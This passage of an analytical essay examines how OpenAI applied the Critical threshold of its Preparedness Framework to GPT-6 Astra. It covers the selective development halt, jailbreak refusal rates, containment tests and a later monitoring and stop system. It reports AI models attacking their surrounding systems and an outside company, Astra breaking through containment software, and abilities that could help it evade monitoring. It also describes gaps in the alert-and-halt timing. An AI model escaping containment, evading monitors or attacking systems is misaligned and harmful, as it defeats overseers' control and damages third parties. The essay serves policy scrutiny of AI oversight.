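OpenAI kept the largest run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. OpenAI said in its 1 September post that the larger runs were for future versions of Astra, so the longest delay affected those versions while Astra itself moved towards release.

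### The missing Critical standard

In its announcements between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI described many new protections but did not present any list as its Critical standard. The appendix to the 2025 framework still gave examples of safeguards only for High.

OpenAI did publish parts of what such a standard might contain. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for research. On 1 September it wrote that safeguards for a model like Astra had to cover both people using the model for attacks and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The GPT-6 Astra system card then summarised an internal Safeguards Report. The SAG had used the full report to make its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership had decided that the protections were sufficient for a public launch.

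These documents show roughly what OpenAI did for Astra, but not what it would require of the next Critical model. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But OpenAI published no pass mark for this test, so outsiders can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough.

The evidence that OpenAI could contain Astra during development was mixed. In a test based on the July incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. This is good evidence about Astra's inclinations, at least in situations like the July incident, which OpenAI had just learned from.

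Astra was also much better at breaking out if it tried. The system card describes a test with 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems. Astra defeated ten of them and GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one. OpenAI says it doesn't depend on any of this software alone, because further barriers surround the software. The UK's AI Security Institute separately found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had too little time to test whether Astra would succeed.

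OpenAI judged these measures sufficient, and it may have been right. But a year earlier, Stein-Perlman had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI didn't state how much assurance it needed from its safeguards, and it still hadn't done so when it first applied the rule.

### Whether OpenAI followed the rule

The strongest argument that the rule worked is the timing of OpenAI's actions. The 2025 text requires a halt when a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI began restricting work on Astra 25 days before it confirmed that rating. OpenAI also kept the largest run on hold until the new requirements were in place, although the rule's wording allowed the run to resume once OpenAI had specified them.

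OpenAI could also have used outside test results to argue for a lower rating of High. One route to Critical requires a model to attack "many hardened" systems without human help, and the evidence on this was mixed. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke into a current version of a widely used browser after 41 hours in total, and into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges.

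OpenAI wrote that the work had delayed frontier research, and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the workloads it covers. According to Forlini, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cybersecurity. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that a developer that stopped alone could leave the world less safe.

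OpenAI's instruction was to "halt further development", but it stopped only the Astra development activities that failed its new security requirements and let the others continue. In effect, it applied the rule to individual workloads rather than to the whole model. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters that its requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

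This is consistent with the text if the new security requirements were the Critical standard. Any workload that met them would then be development under that standard, and OpenAI would have no reason to stop it. But on 7 August OpenAI was still putting the requirements in place, and it kept defining them over the following weeks. On this reading, OpenAI can end a halt for some work on the day the halt begins, and it alone decides which work.

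OpenAI could also correctly reply that it technically had no duty to halt before 1 September, because until then it had only failed to rule out Critical. But it had been more cautious with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High without being certain the model had reached that level. If the duty began on 1 September, OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it took effect. People outside the company learned of the restart afterwards and could not examine the safeguards in the system card until 3 September.

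If the promise is read literally, OpenAI did not keep it. It did serve much of the promise's purpose, and the selective pause may have been the better policy. The 2025 rule has no exemption for safety work, so stopping all work on Astra would also have stopped OpenAI from training it to refuse attacks. But if OpenAI thought the rule was too broad, it could have amended it before acting on it. Instead, it worked out the details while the model was in development.

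### The models that some experts already considered Critical

Several experts thought OpenAI should have applied the rule in July. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have safeguards that met the Critical standard before going further. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not cross the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

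Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also thought that, on a plain reading, the models met the Critical threshold. But he noted that the definition requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most serious kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

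OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given the research model that rating. It did not explain why in its August account of the incident. Johnston's point is one possible reason. The models had also attacked as a group over many days, sharing what they found. It is unclear whether the definition covers what many copies can do together or only what one can do alone.

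The difference may have mattered little for the research model, because OpenAI locked away its weights. In some respects, OpenAI stopped more work in July, without a Critical rating, than in August, when it suspected one was warranted. Immediately after the July incident, it paused a whole class of work in its research clusters, then decided workload by workload what could safely restart. In August it let compliant work on Astra continue.

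### The revision that OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised on 18 August to evolve the framework, writing that its models' progress called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". eWeek reported this as an admission that the framework was obsolete, which goes further than what OpenAI wrote. eWeek also suggested a fair test of the revision, which is whether OpenAI turns its emergency safeguards into permanent requirements.

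OpenAI has since published several parts of the new approach, but not a new framework. Its *Safety* page lists a 29 October post on detecting misalignment and a 9 November post on Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which follows a model from research through internal use to public release. Its headings cover containment, alignment testing, monitoring and incidents, but none concerns the pace of AI research or the conditions for halting development.

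The November measures are more specific than those in the framework. OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. For research workloads, OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

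The 35-second limit fixes part of a weakness in the August procedure. Under that procedure, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false before they had to pause the work, so a model could have kept working for up to an hour. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic system gives the order, so the new limit does not help if staff spend half an hour deciding.

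A halt that takes effect within a minute is useful, but the 2025 text still governs when OpenAI must order a halt and when the halt may end.

### How a halt for self-improvement would differ

In the Astra episode, OpenAI gave a model the highest rating under its own policy, announced its suspicion within a day and accepted a delay to its most ambitious training run. Before August 2026 there was no evidence that it would do any of these things. The episode is encouraging in one respect, because it gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI would ignore the Critical level altogether.

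However, OpenAI's method may not work for self-improvement. Astra was dangerous because it might attack other systems or help someone else attack them, so OpenAI could reduce the danger by isolating it, restricting its users and monitoring it. With self-improvement, the danger is the speed of the research, and a research agent in a perfectly secure environment, with no internet connection and every action recorded, could still design its successor in four weeks. If OpenAI again paused only the workloads that failed its security requirements, it could comply with its own reading of the rule without slowing the research.

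OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its announcement about the model, which is almost exactly those four weeks. At that pace, a Critical model could produce the next generation in the time OpenAI needed to strengthen its safeguards for Astra.

A halt would also set OpenAI back further than the August pause did. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for three weeks, from 7 to 28 August, while other research and product work continued. At a company whose research ran at five times its 2024 speed, stopping all AI research for three weeks would lose 15 weeks of progress at the old rate. Rivals with similar models would make that much progress in the same three weeks. According to Forlini, Pachocki told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating such slowdowns "across labs and across countries". Without such tools, OpenAI would find Anthropic's argument against stopping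 unilaterally harder to resist than it did in August.

OpenAI would probably also have weaker evidence to act on. Experts could check that Astra's attack on a browser worked, but no comparable demonstration would establish that an agent was a "superhuman" scientist. The July incident had also alarmed outsiders and put OpenAI under pressure to slow down before it knew what Astra could do. If AI research inside OpenAI became very fast, there might be no victim like Hugging Face to report it.

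Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet. This is the closest precedent for a halt in self-improvement. A similar pause on every agent doing AI research would stop the work that makes self-improvement dangerous.
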